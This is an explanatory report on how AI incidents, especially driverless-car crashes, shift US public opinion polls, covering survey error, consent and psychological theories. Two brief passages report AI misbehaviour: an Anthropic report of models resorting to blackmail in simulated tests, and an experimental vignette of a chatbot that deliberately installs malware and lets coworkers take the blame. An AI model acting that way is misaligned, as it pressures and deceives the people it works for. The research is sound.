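# How Incidents Change Public Attitudes Toward AI, and Which Measures of Public Consent to Trust

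## What counts as public opinion, and what counts as consent?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is the range of views that a population holds about AI systems, the companies that build them and the rules that should govern them. Researchers measure it mainly with surveys. In the United States, the polling firm Gallup, the Pew Research Center and several universities and news organizations ask national samples about AI, and some repeat questions with the same wording to measure change over time.

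The subject becomes politically pressing after an incident, meaning an accident, attack or widely reported failure involving AI that many people hear about at about the same time. For example, a driverless car might kill a pedestrian, or hackers might use an AI system to get into a hospital's records. New polls follow, and politicians, companies and campaigners cite them as the public's verdict on whether the technology should go ahead. That reading is right only if the polls measured what people want and if answering a poll can count as giving or refusing permission. Both assumptions are open to doubt, for different reasons.

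### Salience, attitude and policy preference

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they think of it. Researchers usually measure it with an open-ended question. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is "Advancement of computers/technology". In the poll taken July 1–19, 2026, less than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category (Gallup, 2026). In August and September the share was 1%.

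The low figure partly reflects the question. Good Authority, a site that explains political science, notes that critics think the wording confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it seems, and some people may name what they suppose others care about. Offering AI by name raises the number a little. When Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of issues in June, 1% chose AI as the biggest and another 3% put it second. Letting people choose several issues raises the number much more. In an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Low salience also doesn't mean people are unaware of AI. Pew Research Center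 (2026) found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Pew shortened the question in 2026, but the figure had already reached 47% under the old wording.

An attitude is a general judgment of AI, such as whether it does more harm than good. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans that question each year, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes have worsened. Nearly four in ten now see more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. Attitudes can also be mixed. In October 2026, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society while 50% called it good for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits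 than drawbacks in AI products and 52% felt nervous about them, so at least one in ten must have given both answers.

A policy preference is what a person wants done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) measured one when it found that Americans want to slow AI development and not stop it. So did Quinnipiac University's September poll, in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Some common questions fall between general attitudes and policy preferences. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of Americans call AI's development "too fast", but that judgment does not show whether they want a law, a treaty or simply more patience from the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes most studies for measuring general attitudes but not preferences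 over concrete rules. To measure those preferences, it used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged packages of rules whose features the researchers varied at random. People generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies.

An event can change an issue's salience without changing people's judgments about it, and Gallup's polling offers an example from outside AI. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. In October, after the September 11 attacks, 20% did, and by February 2002 the share was back at 40%. The United States was in recession that autumn, so it is hard to believe that half the people worried about the economy had decided it was fine. More likely, the attacks had drawn their attention away from it.

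The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39.5%, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and people had heard about as much about AI as before. Someone who followed only the data-center question would have reported that the public had turned against AI, although general attitudes had changed little. These changes weren't tied to an incident, but after one, the choice of question can also determine whether a survey appears to show a "backlash".

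### Five ways to express a preference

Suppose a city has to decide whether driverless taxis may carry passengers. The quickest way to find out what residents want is a snapshot poll, which takes each person a few minutes. It records a sample's answers at one moment, without giving people information or time to discuss the question. Most of the figures above come from snapshot polls.

A deliberative poll starts with a random sample of people answering a questionnaire. The organizers then give them balanced material, have them discuss it in small groups, let them question experts and survey them again. The participants don't have to reach agreement. The organizers compare their individual answers from before and after to see what changed.

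A citizens' assembly is smaller and takes longer. A lottery picks the members, who meet for days and agree on joint recommendations. In this example, they might recommend allowing the taxis outside school hours and reviewing the permit after a year. Writers often call deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and similar groups "mini-publics" because the lottery makes each group a rough miniature of the population.

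The city could also hold a referendum, in which every eligible voter may answer the question about taxis and the law determines whether the result binds the council. In an election, voters choose people, and taxis are one of dozens of issues on which a candidate takes a position. Because 35% of adults count AI among the most important issues for their 2026 vote and 84% count the cost of living, nobody could infer a district's view of AI from its election result.

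Finally, residents can ride in the taxis or stay out of them. Riding is some evidence of what people think, since riders pay and poll respondents don't. But a rider is choosing the taxi over the bus, not deciding whether the cars belong on the street, and pedestrians can't avoid sharing the street with them by declining to ride. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 60% of those who used AI many times a month or almost daily opposed a data center in their area, nearly as many as the 64% among people who never used it. Kyle Dropp of the polling firm Morning Consult made a similar point in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), saying that Americans take health, money and legal questions to AI but their trust has not kept pace.

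### Samples and margins of error

Polls and mini-publics both let a few people stand for many, so their results depend partly on how the organizers choose those people. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center uses this method for its American Trends Panel, recruiting randomly selected adults and surveying them repeatedly. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the 4,069 panelists sampled in June 2026 responded, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting people who never joined the panel or have since dropped out.

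An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have volunteered to answer surveys. Pollsters weight their answers so that the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. This is cheaper than probability sampling and the results can be good, but no one knows what chance a given person had of being in the pool. In *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, therefore reserves the margin of sampling error for probability samples. Opt-in polls sometimes come with a "credibility interval" instead, also written as plus or minus, which AAPOR warns rests on assumptions that may be difficult to validate.

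The margin of error describes how far a sample's result is likely to lie from the result of asking everybody. If a share p of the population holds a view and the pollster draws n people at random, the standard error of the sample's figure is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The expression is largest when p is one half, where it gives

margin of error = 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.98/√n.

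For a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 0.98/√1,000, or about 3.1 percentage points. A sample of 2,000 reduces it only to 2.2 points, and cutting it to half of 3.1 takes 4,000 people.

Claims about an incident's effect on opinion nearly always compare a poll taken before it with one taken after, and both polls have error. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Because the squares of independent errors add, the margin for the difference between two such polls is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A four-point rise in the share of people who fear AI could therefore be chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises readers to distrust almost any comparison of just two polls and to look for the same movement across several.

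Weighting widens a poll's margin of error. Pollsters have to give more weight to the kinds of people they reach too seldom, and unequal weights make the results less precise. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026 had 1,330 respondents, which by the simple formula gives a margin of 0.98/√1,330, or about 2.7 points. The published design effect was 1.68, so the margin grows by the square root of that, roughly 1.30, to 3.5 points. The 1,330 weighted interviews were about as precise as 790 unweighted ones.

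Many pollsters don't adjust the margin of error for weighting, according to Langer Research Associates, a survey firm that offers a calculator for doing so. The Washington AI Network's survey of 1,501 adults reported an "unweighted" margin of 2.5 points, which is 0.98/√1,501, although Morning Consult had weighted the results. With a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin would be 3.3 points.

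Each of the two Annenberg waves has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for a change between them is about 4.9. The 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers is far outside that margin, but the movements of two or three points in expected impact and in views on regulation are well inside it. The 1,241 people who answered both times provide a further check. The average change in their own answers on data centers was 12.5 points, with a margin of under four.

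Subgroup results need more caution. Of the Annenberg respondents who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect. So people can have a favorable attitude toward AI and still prefer more regulation. But the optimistic group had only 84 people, which gives the 43% a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap between the groups is much larger than that, but the 43% is only a rough estimate.

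This applies only to sampling error. Question wording and who declines to answer can distort a result by more than the margin of error, and this report covers both later.

### Approval, advice and authorization

A patient who tells a friend that she trusts her surgeon is reporting approval. If the hospital asks patients how it should run its surgical ward and she sends in a recommendation, she is advising. When she signs the consent form, she authorizes the operation, which would otherwise be an assault. She may feel equally warm toward the surgeon in all three cases, but only the signed form gives him the right to operate.

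Public preferences about AI divide in the same way. A snapshot poll reports approval or disapproval. Quinnipiac's respondents knew that saying yes to safety standards would not bring any into force. If their answers had been binding, some of them would surely have asked who was going to write the standards. A mini-public normally advises, and its effect depends on uptake, which is what the responsible authority does with the advice, if anything. An election authorizes officials to decide within their powers, and a binding referendum authorizes or forbids a particular act. An advisory referendum only advises. A customer who accepts an AI product's terms authorizes certain dealings between herself and the company, but it takes a further argument to show that she has consented on behalf of her neighbors.

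Authorization matters because of legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. Lundgren and Tallberg link legitimacy to public preferences, arguing that regulation in line with what citizens want is more likely to win their compliance and keep their trust. That may well be true, but it concerns how a rule will fare rather than whether a government has the right to make it. A government can lack that right even when it does exactly what the majority wants, and an elected government can have it even when polls show that most people oppose the decision. Philosophers disagree about what else legitimacy requires, and the choice among the five forms depends partly on that dispute.

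The distinction between public opinion and consent is hardest to maintain just after an incident. In ordinary months, when 1% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem, there is little pressure on anyone to seek a mandate on AI. In the online magazine The Argument, the commentator Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue more salient. If so, the event that creates demand for a decision is likely to change the poll answers the decision will be based on. Alarm without an incident can have a milder version of the same effect. ABC News published its October 2026 poll while lawmakers were weighing whether to act on technology leaders' warnings, three weeks after President Trump met AI executives at the White House.

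Waiting for calmer answers also has a drawback. An incident may have taught people something true about the technology, in which case a poll from the month before records what they thought when they knew less. A legislator who has to vote a few weeks after a fatal crash can have polls from before and after it, but not yet one that shows whether the change in opinion lasted.

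## Why would one event change many minds?

After a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice, the next poll may show that people who have never met the victim have changed their answers about AI in general. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several explanations, most of them long before chatbots existed. The explanations overlap, but they differ on what changes in a person's mind, and therefore on which survey answers should shift and for how long.

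### Ease of recall

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

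A widely reported AI failure could affect estimates of frequency the way a famous name does. People who remember it vividly should give higher estimates of how often AI systems fail, although one more failure hardly changes the true rate. Their estimates should rise most for failures of the same kind and fall as the memory fades. This prediction covers only estimates of frequency, because a person can think failures are common without thinking less of AI's benefits or wanting any particular law.

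### Small accidents as warnings

Paul Slovic, another psychologist, wanted to know why some accidents matter far more to the public than their casualties would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how familiar and controllable they were. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and "unknown" covers those that seem new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both.

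Slovic argued that an accident with such a technology signals what may come next. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it brought stricter regulation and enormous costs to the whole industry. A train crash that kills many people may have much smaller consequences, because people already know how trains crash. By the same reasoning, a driverless car that crashes because of worn brakes should disturb people less than one that accelerates toward a pedestrian for reasons its engineers can't explain.

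Some laboratory evidence on AI fits this idea. In the experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treated an AI's failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence of how well it performs overall. They drew equally broad conclusions from its success at tasks humans find hard, so the same habit can produce too much confidence in AI as well as alarm.

### Amplification

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, describes journalists, officials, campaigners and friends as relay stations between an event and the public. Each selects part of the information, interprets it and passes it on with more or less emphasis. People then avoid a product or demand regulation, and their reactions become news. The effects can spread to other companies and other technologies. Relays can also play down a risk, so a hazard that kills many people each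 year can attract little attention.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports that the press covered more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms over three years. In one, an automated system in Michigan wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud and seized millions of dollars from them. Presumably the average citizen never heard of most of these incidents. If Kasperson and colleagues are right, coverage and official reaction explain which incidents became widely known better than the damage does, and opinion may shift again months later when a legislature holds hearings. The framework's weakness is that anyone can call a large reaction amplification and a small one attenuation after the fact, so a real test has to measure coverage separately from opinion.

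### Answers put together on the spot

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold a mixture of favorable and unfavorable considerations on most issues, rather than a finished opinion. They answer a survey question from whichever considerations are on their mind at that moment.

Suppose a woman has ten considerations about AI, four of them negative, and answers a poll question based on one picked at random. She will answer negatively 40% of the time. If an incident adds three negative considerations, she has seven out of thirteen, and the chance rises to 54%. If she has forgotten all three by the following spring, it falls back to 40%. A poll of many people like her would show a backlash and then a recovery, although none of them had reconsidered anything they already believed.

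Zaller also had an account of whose answers change. To be moved by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it:

probability of change = probability of receiving × probability of accepting once received.

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also have more reasons to reject them. With invented numbers, inattentive people might have a 0.2 chance of receiving a news story and a 0.8 chance of accepting it if they do, which gives a 0.16 chance of both. For moderately attentive people the chance might be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and for very attentive people 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19, so ordinary news would move the middle group most. If an incident is so prominent that everyone has a 0.95 chance of hearing about it, the figures become 0.76, 0.57 and 0.19, and the least attentive people move most. They also have the fewest other considerations to keep their answers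 stable.

### Trust in a machine after an error

The last explanation is specific to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The forecasts were of outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants had first watched the model make forecasts. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

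However, Longoni and colleagues, reviewing later work, note that people did not punish an algorithm more than a person when the algorithm could learn. More importantly, Dietvorst and his co-authors studied whether people would keep using one particular model whose errors they had seen themselves. National opinion about AI would change this way only if distrust spread from the system that failed to systems that hadn't.

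### Does one failure count against all AI?

Longoni and colleagues tested whether learning of one algorithm's failure leads people to expect others to fail. They ran 13 preregistered studies (the researchers published their plans before collecting data) with 3,724 participants. Several used real news articles about errors in government services, such as miscalculated benefits. People who learned that an algorithm had failed were more inclined to expect a different algorithm to fail than people who learned that a human official had failed were to expect a different official to fail.

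The researchers attribute this to AI systems looking alike to people, as members of an unfamiliar group do. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they belonged to the same group as various agents. Human agents averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. The systems' similarity is mostly an impression, since government agencies buy some from different suppliers and build others themselves.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar spread in moral judgments. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers got the blame. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to act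 immorally. The misdeed raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance.

The difference appeared in a second experiment with 684 people. This time the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still worsened ratings of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not ratings of all humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. A simpler possibility is that everyone has known hundreds of people, so one more bad one barely changes their view of humans, whereas a participant in 2024 might have had very little other experience of AI to weigh against one bad assistant.

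Good experiences with one AI seem to affect attitudes toward AI in general less than bad ones do. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Afterwards they feared that chatbot less and enjoyed it more. They were also less afraid of AI in concrete uses such as medicine, but their fear of more speculative uses and their hope about what AI could do for society stayed the same. However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because with 110 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).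 So it would be premature to conclude that bad news about AI generalizes and good news doesn't.

The spread of distrust is also separate from blame, and the evidence on blame conflicts. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially if the victim died. Longoni and colleagues cite other studies in which people found harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it, and evidence that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person. An incident could therefore make people trust AI less even while they blame the company or the driver.

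### Experiments with news about AI

Other experiments come closer to what happens when people read the news. One, run in May 2024, tested the effect of a single article on 3,165 American adults from an opt-in panel. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, another read a 426-word article about its benefits, and a control group read nothing more. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Compared with the control group, the article on risks lowered the rating by 0.80 points and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40.

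Policy preferences changed less. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits did not lower it. This fits Zaller's account if people have firmer views on regulation than on AI's effects in general, though support for regulation may already have been so high that it had little room to rise. The measured effects may also be too large, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article and couldn't apply that filter to a control group with no article to read.

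Shorter messages have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment published in 2021, tested single sentences about either social progress or a "Pandora's box" of dangers. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference. This is weak evidence against ease of recall as an explanation, since a frightening picture should be easier to remember than a sentence.

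Whether a message affects policy preferences can also depend on its subject. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to spread the technology.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed 815 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some versions of the articles described a model as "thinking" and "deciding", and others described a mechanism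 instead. The wording made little or no difference. For opinions on whether AI is good for society, the data were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

Another 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. On a five-point scale, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers did not change overall.

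Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, but the people who read the neutral articles can serve as a rough control group. The neutral readers' rating of AI's effect on society rose by about 0.10, which puts the difference between the two groups at about half a point. The comparison matters even more for the questions about losing control of AI. Agreement with those fell in every group, and the most likely reason is that the second survey used more extreme statements, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. It fell by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers and by about 0.55 among everyone else. So the alarming articles probably did increase fear of losing control, even though the Doomsday readers agreed with these statements less than before.

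Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, asked whether people distrust news of a discovery because it involves AI. In March and April 2024, they surveyed 1,491 members of a probability-based US panel. Half read short texts about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, and the rest read about non-AI scientific findings in the same fields. Trust was lower in the AI advances than in the non-AI findings, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

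These differences partly reflect the texts. The one on AI and dating described chatbots as romantic partners, while its counterpart described the brain chemistry of love, and many people might trust the second more even if no computer were involved. The study is more useful as a test of Slovic's dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity, because participants also rated how afraid each text made them and how well they understood it. The researchers estimate that fear and poor understanding together account for only about 23% of the trust gap in language, 20% in dating and 9% in medicine. Excitement and expected benefit account for about 80% of the gap in medicine. The study did not test Slovic's claim about accidents, because none of the texts described one.

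A British experiment shows the clearest limits on spillover. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a probability sample of 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a note attributing it to ChatGPT. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but it had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on concern about misinformation online.

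Wang and colleagues had also given half the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand, expecting it to make the label more damaging. Instead, the explanation reduced the label's effect by 0.160 points. Given the average effect, this implies that the label caused a loss of roughly a quarter of a point without the explanation and less than a tenth with it. Drawing attention to AI, at least in neutral terms, made people less wary of the label.

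### Which explanations survive

Zaller's account fits these results best. Answers moved most on the subjects people had just read about, and support for basic income, on which many people presumably already had a view, did not move at all. Wang and colleagues cite Zaller to explain that result. There is also good evidence that one AI's failure makes people think less of others, although the British experiment shows that a mild reason to doubt one article may not affect how people judge others. The initial loss of trust that Dietvorst and his co-authors found is also well supported, but on its own it explains what users do, not what the public thinks.

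Availability is probably the most familiar explanation, but it has the least direct support here. A proper test would ask people how often AI systems fail, before and after they hear of a failure, and none of these experiments on AI news did that. The experiments also could not test social amplification, because the researchers gave the text directly to every participant. Nobody chose whether to pass it on, and no official or company responded to it.

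### From a reading session to a national event

These experiments are strong evidence that reading something can change an answer, because random assignment makes the groups alike, so the text is the most likely cause of any difference between them. They are much weaker evidence about how far a national incident will change opinion.

One reason is that people answered while the article was still fresh in their minds, which is when Zaller's account implies the largest effect. Nikolova and Angrisani's survey took about four minutes on average, and participants in the study by Hou and colleagues spent 38 minutes on the whole task. The same half-point difference could vanish within days or last for years, and we cannot tell which from a single session.

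Exposure also differs between the experiment and a real incident. Participants had to read the text, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. After a real incident, many people see only a headline and some see nothing. If one adult in three read an article like the one on AI's risks, and it had the same effect on them, the average rating would fall by about 0.27 points instead of 0.80. But a real incident can produce weeks of coverage and conversation, and the effect of one article may not predict the effect of fifty.

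Those fifty articles would also disagree with one another. A company might blame a human operator, and politicians might take opposite sides, giving their supporters reasons to reject what they hear. Most of the experimental texts argued only one side. Participants who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article can also guess what the researcher is looking for, and some will answer accordingly. Much of the material covered risks or advances in general, or an invented misdeed by an office chatbot, and none of it covered a death that was national news.

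So these effects could be larger or smaller than those a poll would find after an incident. Researchers sometimes get a better test by luck, when a real event happens during a survey. Whether someone answered the day before or the day after is then close to random.

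## What happened to opinion after driverless-car crashes?

Driverless cars offer the longest record of how the public reacts when one kind of AI product kills someone. The crashes have exact dates, and pollsters asked some of the same questions about the cars for most of a decade. In the best-known crash, on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a driverless vehicle killing a pedestrian on a public road, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018). Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state.

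### Fear before and after Tempe

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% were afraid, the same share as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017). By December 2017 the share had dropped to 63%, but in April 2018, about three weeks after Herzberg's death, it was 73%. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, attributed the increase to the Tempe crash and other recent incidents.

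Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 10-point rise. AAA interviewed 1,014 adults in April, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *National survey shows increasing fear of driverless vehicles*. If the December sample was about as large, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points. Weighting and leaving out adults who don't drive both widen it. AAA later published margins of 4.3 and 4.4 points for samples of 949 and 888 drivers, so the margin for the difference between two such samples would be about 6 points.

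It is harder to establish what caused the rise. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any good news comparable in scale to the Tempe crash. It was, if anything, lower in April 2018 than in early 2017, even though the first pedestrian death had happened in between. The December figure may also have been unusually low by chance, in which case the next one would probably have been higher even without a crash.

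Korosec also reports that fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. If each wave had about 250 millennial drivers, the margin of error for that change is about 9 points, so the rise is probably real. But with a group that small, the 15-point rise is not clearly different from the 10-point rise among all drivers.

In early 2019, AAA found that 71% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars and attributed the figure to the crashes of 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The share fell to 55% by 2022, then rose to 68% in January 2023, a bigger increase than the one after Tempe. AAA's research director told Automotive Fleet, in *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023), that he had not expected the increase. He pointed to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance systems, but named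 no single crash. The share was about two-thirds in 2024, according to Teslarati's *Two-thirds of drivers are ‘afraid’ of self-driving cars*, and 61% in January 2025. AAA does not seem to have published a figure for 2026.

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 73% in 2018 to 61% in 2025, probably because more drivers were unsure, not because fear declined. In 2018, 20% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In 2025, according to InsideEVs, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure. Among drivers who chose between fear and trust, 78% were afraid in 2018 and 82% in 2025. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that people mostly completed the 2025 survey online. Some of the increase in unsure answers could come from the way AAA asked, if the 2018 survey offered "unsure" less openly.

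Questions from different pollsters are even harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that in May 2017, 56% of adults would not want to ride in a driverless car. A few months earlier, AAA had found that 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in one. Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than combining the two polls into a trend.

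### Other evidence from 2016 and 2018

Morning Consult's polls are better evidence about Tempe because they were larger and closer together in time. The firm surveyed 2,201 adults in mid-January 2018 and 2,202 between March 29 and April 1. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, while the share who thought they were safer fell from 33% to 27%. On balance, at least 8 of the 14 points came from people who had held neither view in January. That is consistent with Zaller's view that many people put together an answer from whatever they have heard recently.

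Only 60% of respondents in the second poll had seen, read or heard at least some news about the Uber crash. If the crash changed only their answers, the share saying "less safe" must have risen by about 23 points among them. However, 40% had also heard about a second crash. On March 23, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway median in California and killed its driver. Amitai Bin-Nun of Securing America's Future Energy, a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often lumps such systems together with fully autonomous vehicles.

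An earlier Tesla crash had a much smaller effect on opinion. It happened on May 7, 2016, but became public only on June 30. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed car owners before the news, from May 30 to June 7, and after it, from July 12 to 20, according to CIO's *U.S. driver interest in self-driving cars dips slightly after Tesla crash*. The share who named Tesla when asked which self-driving cars they knew of rose from 23% to 55%. Fortune (2016) reports that awareness of the technology rose by about 10 points and interest in it fell by about 3. The July survey had just over 1,500 respondents. If the earlier survey was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is about 3.6 points, so interest may not have changed. The Boston Consulting Group also ran a survey that July and found no significant change from the previous August.

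The Tempe crash may have moved opinion more because the victim was a pedestrian who had never chosen to use the car. But the difference in results might come from the questions, since the 2016 surveys asked about interest in the technology and the 2018 polls asked about fear and safety, which a death bears on more directly.

The largest shift appeared in social media data. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) used sentiment analysis to classify over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the 2018 crashes as positive or negative. Negative tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46% of the total.

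That 32-point rise is more than twice what Morning Consult found, and it probably overstates the change in public opinion, because people choose whether to tweet and a death gives critics a reason to. Suppose 100 people were tweeting about the cars before the crash, 14 of them negatively, and another 100 joined in afterwards, 78 of them negatively. The negative share would rise from 14% to 46% even if nobody in the original group had changed their mind. A tweet that only reports that a car killed a woman may also count as negative, whatever its writer thinks of the technology.

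### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Two polls with the same question and method can show that opinion changed between their dates. To know how much of the change a crash caused, we would also need to know what the later poll would have found without the crash. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use the earlier poll instead.

The estimated effect in AAA's 2018 figures depends heavily on what the level of fear would have been in April without a crash. Using December's 63% gives an effect of 10 points. If fear had kept falling at its 2017 pace, it would have been about 58% by April, and the effect would be 15 points. If December was a low outlier and the true level was 70%, the effect would be only 3 points.

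*Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) identifies four possible sources of error in comparing surveys taken before and after an event. The people who answer afterwards may differ from those who answered before. Something else may have affected opinion in the meantime, such as the second Tesla crash in 2018. People may have anticipated the event, though that is hardly a concern with a car crash. They may also report their views less accurately afterwards, for example if enthusiasm for driverless cars seems tasteless so soon after a death. The paper also shows that a common remedy, setting quotas so that both samples have the same mix of people, can make the error worse.

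Even so, two organizations asking different questions found increases of 10 and 14 points within three weeks of Herzberg's death. The most plausible explanation is that the crashes and the reaction to them made Americans more afraid, but the estimates of the effect could easily be off by several points.

### When an event interrupts a survey

*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes a better comparison, which is possible when an event happens while a survey is under way. People interviewed before the event serve as a control group for people interviewed after it. The estimated effect is the later group's average answer minus the earlier group's. The paper illustrates the method with the January 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris, which took place while a European survey was in progress in France.

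A poll that interviewed 200 people a day from March 12 to March 24, 2018, could have compared answers from just before and just after the Tempe crash. A gradual trend would have had little effect in that time, since fear of driverless cars changed by only about a third of a point a week in 2017. Unlike the experiments with mock articles, such a poll would have measured the response to a real death and real news coverage. Neither AAA nor Morning Consult was conducting one on the day of the crash, so their data can't be used this way.

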